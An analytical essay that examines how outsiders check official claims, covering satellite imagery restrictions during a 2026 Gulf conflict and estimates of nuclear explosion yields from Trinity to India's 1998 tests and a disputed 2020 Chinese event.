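Identifying the battery required detailed satellite images, which became much harder to obtain that spring. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 6 March the company began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.

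On 4 April Planet began withholding the images indefinitely, including those it had taken since about 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so voluntarily, and said it would make exceptions case by case. Vantor, another large American supplier, had also restricted access but said it was following its own policies.

American satellite companies' licences let the US government order them to withhold images, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used it. It may not need to, because it is the companies' largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger pointed out in an article summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

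The stated purpose was to stop Iran using the images to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair, one of the Middlebury researchers, accepted that risk but told CJR that a two-week delay would deal with it. He guessed that the government wanted to avoid further embarrassment. Early images had helped show that the United States had probably struck an Iranian school, killing 175 people, while the Pentagon still disputed this. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

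The case for a long delay is stronger than Lair allowed. Aircraft and troops move within two weeks, but radars and fuel tanks often do not, and Iran could use an old image to see which strikes had failed and where to aim again. This argument depends on Iran having no other source of images. In May CJR reported that Iran had its own satellite data and that there was no evidence it had used American companies' images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered images of the same places.

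Analysts turned to other suppliers. Airbus in France sold detailed images for a few hundred dollars each. The European Union's Copernicus programme provides free images, but the sharpest optical images have a resolution of ten metres, so a missile launcher would fill about one pixel. These images can show a flattened district but would not have identified the battery at Riffa. Copernicus also has radar satellites that work at night and through cloud, and the investigative group Bellingcat used the radar data to map damage in Iran and the Gulf.

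The Washington Post used images released by Iran, which had an interest in exaggerating its success. Its reporters checked them for forgery by laying them over the latest available Planet images and newer, coarser ones from Copernicus. The before-and-after comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. To check for selection bias, the reporters searched older Planet images separately and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures had not captured. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

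IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* reports that BBC Verify found at least 20 American military facilities hit, while some analysts put the number of bases as high as 28. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because BBC Verify's is a minimum.

Copernicus also restricts access to some images. According to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026), Bellingcat found in October that images of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank had been arriving about 24 hours later than usual since 28 March. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that it restricted some images but did not say which areas were affected. In July the EU had also announced a delay for the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, but Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone* reports that the EU withdrew the decision after two weeks. A day's delay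 hardly affects a count of damaged buildings made months later, but it matters much more to someone testing a government's claim the morning after a strike.

By early July Planet had restored access to images of nearly 800 sites in Iran, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), but images of most of the Middle East remained restricted. Analysts could use the restored images to study wrecked Iranian ammunition stores, docks and missile bases. As a result, American claims about damage to Iran became easier to check than American claims about damage to US bases.

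## Nuclear yield from debris, photographs and archives

The yield of a nuclear explosion is expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. One kiloton (kt) is 4.184 trillion joules. No instrument measures yield directly, so every published figure is an estimate based on the explosion's effects or debris. The Trinity test of 16 July 1945 left melted sand, timed photographs and a large paper archive. Estimates based on these sources have risen from 10 kt on the day of the test to 24.8 kt in 2021.

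The Trinity device had a core of about 6 kg of plutonium inside a heavy uranium shell, the tamper, and exploded on top of a 30-metre tower in the New Mexico desert. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports that its designers' predictions of the yield ranged from less than 1 kt to as much as 45 kt.

### Fermi's scraps of paper

The physicist Enrico Fermi watched the Trinity test from about 16 kilometres away and dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. The wave carried them 2.5 metres, and from this he estimated a yield of 10 kt. He left no account of the calculation, but *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs how he might have done it.

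By that distance, the part of the wave that pushed air outwards would have been about 500 metres thick. At the speed of sound it would have taken about a second and a half to pass, so air that moved 2.5 metres in that time must have reached a peak speed of about 3.4 metres per second. A hemispherical wave with that thickness and peak air speed carries about 1.5 kt of energy. A formula probably well known at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, put this energy at about 15 per cent of the yield, which gives a yield of 10 kt.

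The 15 per cent share is the weakest part of the estimate. An early computer calculation put the share at 1.6 per cent, which would have implied an impossible yield of 90 kt. Fermi's figure of 10 kt was enough to show that the bomb had worked, but his method leaves out the energy that escaped as light and heat, so Katz treats the figure as a lower bound.

Katz also found that the laboratory's official history mistakenly gives the movement of the paper as 2.5 feet instead of the 2.5 metres in Fermi's memorandum. The energy in the wave depends on the square of the air's speed, so anyone who relied on the history would calculate a yield of about 1 kt.

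### Counting fissions in the debris

The most reliable measurement in 1945 came from radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive elements. *Weapons Radiochemistry* (Hanson and Oldham, 2021) describes how a team under Herbert Anderson and Nathan Sugarman made the measurement.

1. The team collected debris from the crater. A tank with a lead lining drove in and took soil through a trap door in its floor, while a second tank fired rockets into the crater and recovered them by cable.
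2. They counted the fissions. A plutonium nucleus that splits leaves lighter nuclei, or fission products, such as zirconium-97. Chemists purified several of these and measured their radioactivity with Geiger counters. To convert radioactivity into a number of fissions, they irradiated plutonium in a small reactor and counted the fissions there separately.
3. They measured the plutonium that had not split by counting the alpha particles it gave off.
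4. They calculated the fraction of the plutonium that had split:

   fraction = fissions ÷ (plutonium atoms left + fissions)

5. The last step converts that fraction into energy. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, use a value of 18.2 kt for each kilogram of plutonium that splits:

   yield = mass of plutonium × fraction × 18.2 kt per kg

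If a sample indicates one fission for every five plutonium atoms left over, one-sixth of the plutonium fissioned, and a 6 kg core would have yielded 18.2 kt. The analyst does not need to know how much of the bomb's debris is in the sample, because only the ratio matters. But the sample must contain fission products and plutonium in the same proportions as all the debris.

This condition was the hardest to meet because elements condense at different temperatures as a fireball cools, and some fission products start out as gases and drift away from the plutonium. Anderson and Sugarman used products that had never been gases and compared several of them, but the calculated fraction still varied by about 20 per cent from sample to sample. Their result, 18.6 kt, became the official yield.

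Nobody could repeat the measurement later, because the most useful fission products decay within days or months. In 1963 the government nevertheless raised the official figure to 21 kt, without explaining why in its published lists of tests. Selby and colleagues traced the change to internal memos by Charles Browne, who then led the Los Alamos radiochemistry group. He had reinterpreted the 1945 data using two 1946 tests of similar bombs at Bikini Atoll. Selby and colleagues call his reinterpretation reasonable but doubt it was accurate to within 10 per cent, because the Bikini bombs exploded at different heights and in very different surroundings.

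### The 2021 revision

The Los Alamos chemists found a way to count fission products that have since decayed. Zirconium-95 and zirconium-97, which condense from a fireball much as plutonium does, had decayed into stable molybdenum-95 and molybdenum-97 within two years of the test. Desert soil already contained both molybdenum isotopes in fixed natural proportions, and the decayed zirconium shifted those proportions by a few hundredths of a per cent. Mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by mass, have only recently become precise enough to measure such a small change routinely.

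Selby and colleagues dissolved thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass from the test site. They measured some isotopes with mass spectrometers and others by traditional counting of radioactive decay. Using these measurements, computer simulations and a statistical model, they estimated the yield at 24.8 kt, plus or minus 2. This range slightly overlaps the one they gave for the older figure. Hanson and Oldham call the 1945 work "remarkably accurate", although its estimate was a quarter below the new one.

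The 2021 assessment had 17 authors, all of whom worked at Los Alamos, and the laboratory's own research fund paid for it. They made new measurements on the glass, so their work was independent of the first estimate, but not of the institution that had produced it. The laboratory had no obvious reason to want a higher figure for a 76-year-old test, and the result contradicted its own staff's earlier figure. But the article does not include the thirteen sets of measurements or enough detail for an outsider to rerun the simulations. The National Security Archive (2024), a private group that publishes declassified documents, still gave 21 kt as the Energy Department's official estimate and described 24.8 kt as unofficial.

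### Trinitite from a mineral dealer

Outsiders can buy trinitite and test it themselves. In April 2024, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon presented *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* to the American Physical Society, reporting yields of 5.8 to 14.9 kt from four samples of trinitite. Their full paper of the same title (2026) gives an average of 9.1 ± 4.5 kt.

The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, bought the samples from a dealer in San Jose. They left each one in front of a gamma-ray detector for 7 to 11 days to measure its leftover plutonium and caesium-137, the only fission product in trinitite that still gives off detectable gamma rays. They used the Los Alamos team's method to calculate the fraction of plutonium that had split.

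Caesium does not reliably indicate the number of fissions, however. About 6.4 per cent of plutonium fissions eventually produce caesium-137, but most of it starts as iodine and xenon, which would still have been gases when the glass formed a few seconds after the explosion. About 0.69 per cent of fissions produce it directly, and that value is uncertain by 36 per cent. Norman and colleagues used 0.69 per cent. With 6.4 per cent, the same measurements would give a yield of only about 1 kt.

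They also assumed that caesium and plutonium were equally likely to end up in the glass. Caesium evaporates more easily, so this makes the estimate too low, as they acknowledge.

In 2024 the researchers described their results as substantially lower than the actual yield of 21 kt. The 2026 paper instead compares them with 14.5 kt, an earlier estimate of the energy from the plutonium core alone. The other 6.5 kt came from fissions in the tamper, which produce very little caesium directly. The correction is sensible, but 14.5 kt is still above the top of their range. The researchers already knew roughly what the answer should be, and their method has a known bias towards low values. Their result is therefore more useful as a test of the method than as evidence against 21 or 24.8 kt.

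Two groups of outsiders had estimated the yield from caesium alone, at 13 kt in 1995 and 40 kt in 1997. Both assumed that 1 per cent of the fission products had settled evenly over 3.8 square kilometres, but later surveys suggest that the glass covered less than a tenth of that area. They also used the larger caesium percentage, and Norman and colleagues found that the two errors almost cancel out. The 1995 estimate was closer to the official yield than Norman and colleagues' estimate, despite its worse assumptions.

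### Taylor's fireball method

The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor needed no debris, because he worked from photographs of the fireball. He had developed the theory in 1941, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He treated the explosion as a sudden release of energy at a single point, so powerful that the normal pressure of the surrounding air made no difference. The size of the fireball then depends on the energy, the density of the air and the time since the explosion. These quantities can be combined in only one way that produces units of energy:

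energy ≈ air density × radius⁵ ÷ time²

Suppose that an analyst measures a radius of 140 metres after 0.025 seconds and takes the air density as 1.2 kg per cubic metre:

1.2 × 140⁵ ÷ 0.025² ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 25 kt

The close match with the 2021 figure is a coincidence. *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* (1950), the second of Taylor's two papers, gives the radius at that moment as 130 metres, which reduces the result to 17 kt. The formula uses the fifth power of the radius, so a radius that is 5 per cent too large raises the yield by 28 per cent, and one that is 5 per cent too small lowers it by 23 per cent.

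Taylor tabulated 25 measurements of the fireball's radius from multiple photographs. He found that radius⁵ ÷ time² stayed nearly constant as the fireball grew from 20 to 185 metres, as his theory predicted. Using many measurements reduced the effect of a mistake in any one of them, though a wrong scale on all the photographs would still have distorted the result.

The formula also needs a multiplier that depends on how extremely hot air behaves. Taylor calculated it from the ratio of specific heats, which is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. This ratio is 1.40 at room temperature. It falls in hot air as the molecules vibrate and absorb energy, but other effects can raise it again. Taylor published a yield for each of four assumed ratios.

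| Assumed ratio | Taylor's yield (tons of TNT) | Yield with the thinner air at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 34,000 | 27,200 |
| 1.30 | 22,900 | 18,300 |
| 1.40 | 16,800 | 13,400 |
| 1.67 | 9,500 | 7,600 |

The last column also corrects Taylor's figure for air density. He used 1.25 kg per cubic metre, which is about right at sea level, but the test site is about 1,500 metres up. Katz puts the density there at 1.0, which lowers every estimate by a fifth.

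Taylor preferred 16,800 tons. He argued from the fireball's steady growth that the effects of heat on the air seemed to cancel out. He also gave a figure of 23,700 tons, which ignored the effect of radiation on the air, but he thought it was probably too high. It is closer to the 2021 estimate, but the correction for thinner air would reduce it to about 19,000 tons. None of his figures includes the energy that radiated out of the fireball, so they should be below the total yield.

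The method can also work for other large explosions. *Explosion analysis from images* (2020) applies it to online videos of the August 2020 explosion in Beirut and gives a yield of 0.6 ± 0.3 kt.

*Explosion analysis from images* disputes the popular story that Taylor revealed a military secret, pointing out that the yields of Trinity and the two bombs dropped on Japan were already public. The story appears in *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* (Baty and Ramsey, 2021), which repeats a claim that his result caused "much embarrassment" in American government circles because the yield was still secret. Taylor was also partly an insider. He had written the 1941 theory for a British government committee after being told that a fission bomb might be possible, and the director of Los Alamos sent him clearer prints of some photographs. His calculation was independent of the radiochemistry, but he depended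 on Los Alamos for the pictures, their timing and their scale.

### Reconstructing Hiroshima's yield

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 used uranium in a gun-type design that nobody had tested beforehand. Analysts could not estimate its yield from the Trinity test because, as Heatherly (2003) notes in *Hiroshima Bomb's Explosive Yield Less Than Reported*, that test used a different type of bomb. The Nagasaki bomb had the same design as the Trinity device, so analysts could estimate its yield from tests.

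There were no radiochemical measurements of the Hiroshima explosion and no usable pictures of the fireball's growth. A scientist filmed the explosion from an aircraft about 19 miles away, but the developing machine tore the film and stripped off the image. *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions* (Malik, 1985), a Los Alamos report, therefore reconstructed the yield from the bomb's effects and the mission records.

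The best instrument record came from pressure gauges that a second aircraft had dropped by parachute. To use it, Malik needed to know how high the gauges were when the blast reached them, but the written accounts disagreed about the aircraft's height. The strike report gave 30,200 feet, the unit's historical narrative 31,600 and the log of the officer in charge of the bomb 32,700. The timing of the pressure record implied about 35,000 feet, which Malik thought improbable for a B-29 with that load. A navigator's log, which he found printed inside the covers of a popular history, helped resolve many other inconsistencies but not the disagreement about height.

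Malik also compared damage in the two cities. If the same kind of damage extended to different distances, the ratio of the yields is roughly the cube of the ratio of those distances. He considered empty petrol cans the most credible evidence. British investigators had found similar proportions of undamaged cans 1.74 kilometres from the point below the explosion in Hiroshima and 1.95 kilometres from it in Nagasaki. Taking the Nagasaki yield as 21 kt gives:

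21 kt × (1.74 ÷ 1.95)³ ≈ 14.9 kt

Another estimate came from a wooden shrine on the roof of an electric company's building. The flash had turned the outer 0.10 millimetres of the cypress wood to charcoal. Japanese researchers heated similar wood to measure the energy this required, and Malik calculated a yield of 14 to 15 kt from their result.

| Evidence | Yield | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
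| Pressure gauges | 16 kt | Height and distance of the gauges |
| Similar heat damage in both cities | 14 kt | Nagasaki's yield |
| Charred cypress | 15 kt | Heating experiments |
| Similar blast damage in both cities | 15 kt | Nagasaki's yield |
| British study of damaged objects | 12 kt | Tests with scale models and explosives |
| Radiation dose in roof tiles | 17 kt | Calculated gamma-ray doses |
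| Radioactivity in sulphur | 15 kt | Calculated neutron doses |
| Design calculation | 15 kt | Theory of the bomb |

Malik estimated the Hiroshima yield at 15 kt, with outside limits of 20 per cent (12 to 18 kt). The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them depend on the Nagasaki yield. If the Nagasaki bomb had released 24.8 kt, the figure now proposed for Trinity, the petrol-can method would give 17.6 kt for Hiroshima. But Malik's estimate of 21 kt for Nagasaki also drew on the Bikini tests, so a revision of Trinity alone does not show that this estimate was wrong.

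A later review of survivors' radiation doses, published by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), re-examined the bomb's tilt when it exploded and put it at 15 degrees, plus or minus 3. The tilt affects estimates based on radioactive sulphur found close to the point below the explosion. The sulphur calculation in Malik's report had also used 15 degrees.

Malik's estimates also differed from the government's official yields at the time, which were 13 kt for Hiroshima and 23 kt for Nagasaki. President Harry Truman had given 20,000 tons for both bombs, and Malik partly blamed this for the confusion that followed. Truman's figure was close for Nagasaki but a third too high for Hiroshima, and outside even Malik's widest limits.

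## Nuclear yield from seismic records

The methods that worked for Trinity need debris or a view of the fireball, which outsiders normally can't get from an underground explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground after a 1963 treaty banned testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. From then on, foreign analysts relied mainly on each explosion's seismic waves.

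### From magnitude to yield

The fastest of these are P waves, pulses of compression that travel through the Earth's interior. Analysts use them to estimate yield as follows.

1. At each station, they measure the height of the P wave on the record, correct it for distance and take the logarithm. The result is the body-wave magnitude, mb. One unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as high.
2. They average the magnitudes from as many stations as possible.
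3. They convert the average into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

   mb = a + b log Y

The constants a and b come from explosions whose yields are known from other evidence. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion at a particular site, and b determines how quickly magnitude rises with yield.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada Test Site. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they give 4.45 and 0.75. An explosion of magnitude 5.2 therefore has two possible yields:

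Nevada: log Y = (5.2 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 1.58, so Y ≈ 38 kt

Kazakhstan: log Y = (5.2 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 1.00, so Y = 10 kt

Both pairs of constants apply to explosions in hard rock below the water table. They differ mostly because the hot upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs more of the P waves than the cooler mantle beneath Kazakhstan. Seismologists call this difference *site bias*. Using other published constants for Nevada changes the estimate much less. The pair in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), 3.87 and 0.86, gives 35 kt instead of 38.

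Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. A magnitude that is 0.1 too high makes the calculated yield about a third too high (33 per cent with the Nevada constants, 36 with the Kazakh ones), and one that is 0.1 too low makes it about a quarter too low. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.25 for the magnitudes of a single event, even after corrections. Averaging 25 stations would reduce a random error of 0.25 to 0.05, or about 15 per cent of the yield. Averaging would not reduce site bias, which affects every station in the same direction.

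Site bias caused a disagreement in 1960, before anyone understood it. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced the same signal as a 5 kt nuclear explosion in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter would not accept this without details to confirm it. Khalturin and his co-authors think the claim makes sense given what seismologists now know. Under the Kazakh constants, 660 tons corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.3, and under the Nevada constants that magnitude corresponds to 3 kt, so site bias explains much, but not all, of the claimed difference.

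### The 150-kiloton dispute

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kt. Neither had ratified the treaty by the mid-1980s, but both said they had kept to it since 1976. The magnitude of the largest Soviet tests rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 in the following years. An explosion of magnitude 6.2 in Nevada would have had a yield of more than 600 kt.

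Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, helped to demonstrate site bias in the early 1970s. In their 1987 article, he and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, describe how slowly the government accepted it. In 1977 officials began subtracting 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes and never explained why they chose that figure, although the evidence already supported subtracting at least 0.40. The Reagan administration then used the resulting yields to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

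The size of the correction decided how serious the alleged violation looked. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh used the formula log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95, which gives these yields for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2:

| Correction for site bias | Calculated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kt |
| 0.20, the official figure from 1977 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk | 173 kt |

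Two separate kinds of measurement supported their figure of 0.45. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface, lose little energy in the hot rock that weakens P waves. For 33 Soviet tests, yields calculated from Rayleigh waves were a third to a quarter of those calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula. Hot rock also slows P waves, and their arrival times at a station in Semipalatinsk implied a correction of about 0.45 too.

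Evernden and Marsh also compared the two countries' test programmes. Without a correction, the Soviet Union would appear to have held no tests between 10 and 14 kt in the first three years of the period studied, and its most common yield would appear to be 80 to 112 kt. Weapons designers need many smaller tests because a thermonuclear weapon uses a small fission bomb, the primary, to ignite its second stage. A correction of about 0.45 made the Soviet pattern resemble the American one. This is weaker evidence than the wave measurements because it assumes that Soviet designers worked in much the same way as American ones.

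The seismologists showed more convincingly that the official conversion was wrong than that the Soviets had fully complied with the 150 kt limit. Even with their correction, the five largest tests came out at 155 to 195 kt, averaging about 175 kt. Evernden and Marsh suspected that the local rock or a slight error in the formula explained the excess, and argued that testing at 175 kt instead of 150 would bring no technical advantage. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had also concluded there was no evidence of cheating.

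In 1988 the two governments checked the conversion by measuring explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada in August and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists placed cables in the ground close to the device and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed them, a method that does not depend on how well the mantle carries P waves. *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998) reports that the joint experiments supported Soviet yields near 150 kt, not the 300 to 500 kt that some Americans had calculated with Nevada constants.

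A later estimate from P waves put the September explosion at about 112 kt. With the Kazakh constants, an explosion of that size has a magnitude of 5.99. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to that magnitude would calculate about 355 kt and wrongly report a violation.

One explosion could not prove that every earlier test had obeyed the limit, and site bias varies even within a test site. Ringdal (1989) found that it differed by 0.13 between two explosions in different parts of the Soviet testing area, enough to change a calculated yield by about half. But Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, recalibrated the site with magnitudes from a fixed network of stations and found a very close fit to yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s, which supports the correction. They were less confident in estimates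 from surface waves, whose height also depends on the depth of the explosion and the stress it releases in the rock.

### India's tests of 11 May 1998

India exploded three nuclear devices simultaneously at Pokhran, Rajasthan, on 11 May 1998. It announced yields of 43 kt for a thermonuclear device, 12 kt for a fission device and 0.2 kt for a small experimental one (Arms Control Wonk, *India's H Bomb Revisited*, 2009). Indian government scientists later put the total at about 60 kt. Foreign seismologists estimated a quarter of that or less.

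Analysts could not even agree on the magnitude. UC San Diego's *1998 India underground nuclear tests* lists preliminary values of 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4 from three catalogues. India's scientists also used their own conversion constants, 4.05 and about 0.77. Together, the three magnitudes and three conversions give yields from 5 to 67 kt for the same event:

| Magnitude | Kazakh constants | Indian constants | Nevada constants |
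|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5 kt | 17 kt | 22 kt |
| 5.2 | 10 kt | 31 kt | 38 kt |
| 5.4 | 18 kt | 57 kt | 67 kt |

Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, used data from 22 stations around the world to estimate the total at 10 to 15 kt. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reports that specialists at Los Alamos and Princeton found his study convincing. A group led by Brian Barker estimated 9 to 16 kt. Neither estimate uses measurements controlled by the Indian government, but both rest on the assumption that Pokhran transmits P waves about as well as the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Nobody had calibrated Pokhran with a large explosion of undisputed yield.

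Sikka and colleagues, of India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, rejected that assumption because the Indian plate differs from the Eurasian one. They cited three American tests of known yield in sandstone and shale. One of 29 kt had a magnitude of 5.1, one of 43 kt had 5.3, and one with three simultaneous 30 kt explosions had 5.4. By that standard, a magnitude of 5.2 to 5.4 could well mean 50 kt. But all three tests took place in the western United States, so the comparison assumes that the deeper rock there and beneath Pokhran absorbs seismic waves in the same way.

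#### The argument about interference

Sikka and his co-authors also argued that the published averages of 5.0 and 5.2 were too low. The two large devices were in shafts a kilometre apart on an east-west line. Waves from both shafts reached stations to the north and south together, but at stations to the east and west, the waves from the farther shaft arrived slightly later, so the crests of one set partly cancelled the troughs of the other. Correcting for this raised the estimated magnitude to 5.39 and the estimated yield to 58 kt.

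Wallace looked for a difference in magnitude between directions and found none, according to Frontline, an Indian magazine. The Indian scientists reasonably answered that the American data he used included few stations to the north, and that about 70 of the stations lay in one narrow band to the north-west. With data from 160 stations, they found the highest magnitudes to the north, as their theory predicted.

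The size of the correction is harder to defend. P waves bound for distant stations leave the explosion steeply downward, so a kilometre between the shafts delays one set by less than a tenth of a second. A tenth of a second would reduce the combined height of two equal waves with a one-second period by about 5 per cent, or 0.02 of a magnitude, while India needed a correction of 0.2 to 0.4. The loss could have been greater if the devices fired at slightly different moments. But Mainstream's *Nuclear Issues* (2009), a detailed review that generally sides with the Indian scientists, reports that in 2001 the British weapons scientist A. Douglas and his colleagues also found the effect to be small.

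#### Calibration on the 1974 test

India's best seismic argument avoids the choice between Nevada and Kazakhstan. India had tested a device at Pokhran in 1974, and some stations recorded both events. Because the waves followed nearly the same paths, the constant a cancels out:

difference in mb = b × log(1998 yield ÷ 1974 yield)

Sikka and colleagues found a magnitude difference of about 0.5, which makes the 1998 total 4.45 times the 1974 yield. They took the 1974 yield as 12 to 13 kt and calculated a 1998 total of 53 to 58 kt.

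They rounded the average difference up to 0.5, in their own favour. The eight stations in their table average 0.475 with the correction for interference and 0.425 without it. Mainstream lists 13 stations and gives a corrected average of 0.45, but still reports a ratio of 4.46, which requires a difference of 0.5 when b is 0.77. With the same b, a difference of 0.45 gives a ratio of only 3.8 and a total yield of 46 to 50 kt.

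The yield of the 1974 test matters even more. The size of the underground cavity, the speed at which the ground rose and the extent of the fractured rock supported India's figure of 12 to 13 kt. P.K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that ground measurements had indicated 10 kt and that the British magnitude corresponded to 8 kt. Wallace put the yield below 5 kt, although Sikka noted that Wallace had co-written a 1994 report giving 10 to 15 kt. Douglas and his colleagues preferred 8 kt and found that the 1998 total was 3.1 times as large.

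| Assumed 1974 yield | 1998 total with Douglas's ratio (3.1) | 1998 total with Sikka's ratio (4.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kt | 16 kt | 22 kt |
| 8 kt | 25 kt | 36 kt |
| 13 kt | 40 kt | 58 kt |

India also had evidence from surface waves. Their magnitudes averaged 3.62, which a standard formula converts to 58 kt. Evernden, who had defended the Soviet Union's compliance, thought the surface waves agreed with India's claim. But the four American values ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, equivalent to 32 to 95 kt, and the later doubts about surface waves apply here too.

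Chemists at India's Department of Atomic Energy analysed debris from the thermonuclear shaft and reported a yield of 50 kt, plus or minus 10. Radiochemistry is usually the best method, but only the department had the samples. Carey Sublette, an American analyst, objected that the department's analysis also relied on a cavity radius of 40 metres. If yield is proportional to the cavity's volume, a radius 10 per cent smaller would reduce the estimated yield by 27 per cent.

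The official total of about 60 kt is unsupported because it depends on both the highest estimate for 1974 and a generous correction to the 1998 magnitudes. Wallace's estimate of 10 to 15 kt requires either conditions like those in Kazakhstan or a very low yield in 1974. A total between 25 and 50 kt fits the seismic records with fewer doubtful assumptions.

### The tests of 13 May

Two days later India announced two more explosions, of 0.5 and 0.3 kt. No station outside India is known to have recorded them. The nearest station cited in the dispute, at Nilore in Pakistan, was 740 kilometres away, and its record for that day shows no apparent signal.

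A missing signal sets an upper limit on the yield, but analysts disagreed about that limit. The Los Angeles Times reported 10 to 20 tons, while Frontline reported Wallace's limit as 100 to 150 tons. Barker's group gave 30 to 300 tons. All three limits are well below the 800 tons India claimed.

Sikka and his co-authors replied that Barker's group had calculated its limit from its own low estimate for 11 May. If that day's total was 60 kt, the same method would put the limit for 13 May at 100 to 1,000 tons, and the stations could have missed an 800-ton explosion. This objection is valid, but it makes the claim for 13 May depend on the disputed claim for 11 May. India may well have fired both devices, but the seismic records cannot confirm it, and they make a yield of 800 tons doubtful.

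### Santhanam's statement

K. Santhanam belonged to the core group behind the tests and had directed the preparation of the test site. In August 2009 he contradicted his own government, saying that "the yield in the thermonuclear device test was much lower than what was claimed". Arms Control Wonk treated this as an admission of what everyone else already knew. American officials had also told the trade journal Nucleonics Week that Livermore analysts believed the second stage had failed to ignite.

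But Santhanam did not publish any new measurements. He cited seismic data and expert opinion from around the world, so his statement is not separate evidence for the low estimates. He had worked for India's defence research organisation, whose instrument for measuring ground acceleration had malfunctioned on the day. M.K. Narayanan, the national security adviser, said the organisation had no part in measuring the yield. Santhanam also had the policy aim of keeping India out of the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

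Iyengar suggested in 2000 that less than 10 per cent of the fusion fuel might have burned, and he too wanted more tests. Mainstream says he disputed the device's efficiency but not its official yield. Arms Control Wonk says he used calculations similar to Wallace's.

A low yield would not by itself prove that the thermonuclear device failed. India said it had limited the yield to protect a village five kilometres away. Ray Kidder, a former Livermore weapons designer, told the Los Angeles Times that even an explosion as small as the one Wallace described could have come from a thermonuclear device.

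### The event in China in June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He said it was very unlikely to be anything but "a singular explosion", as Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports.

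A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to 5 tons with the Kazakh constants and 36 tons with the Nevada ones. Both formulas describe much larger explosions, so neither result is reliable at this size. Khalturin and colleagues also worked out the highest magnitude that an explosion in hard rock can normally produce, using charges as small as 80 kilograms. If the event was an explosion, that relation puts its yield at 2.6 tons or more.

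The United States alleged that China had used *decoupling*, firing a device in a large cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies estimate that this could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, compared with a record of 70 in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock.

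*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German research institute SWP, attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the US State Department and multiplies it to get 200 to 400 tons. It then treats that yield as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments have smaller yields. This reasoning is circular, because the larger yield follows only if China hid a test in a cavity. Yeaw himself said that the size of the explosion could not be determined from the seismic data, according to a report carried by Jewish World Review.

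The station belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The CTBTO (2026) said it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", and that it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that.

SWP suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. But the coordinates in the CTBTO's statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for one cavity. Locations for such weak signals may be badly wrong, so the distance does not rule out a collapse.

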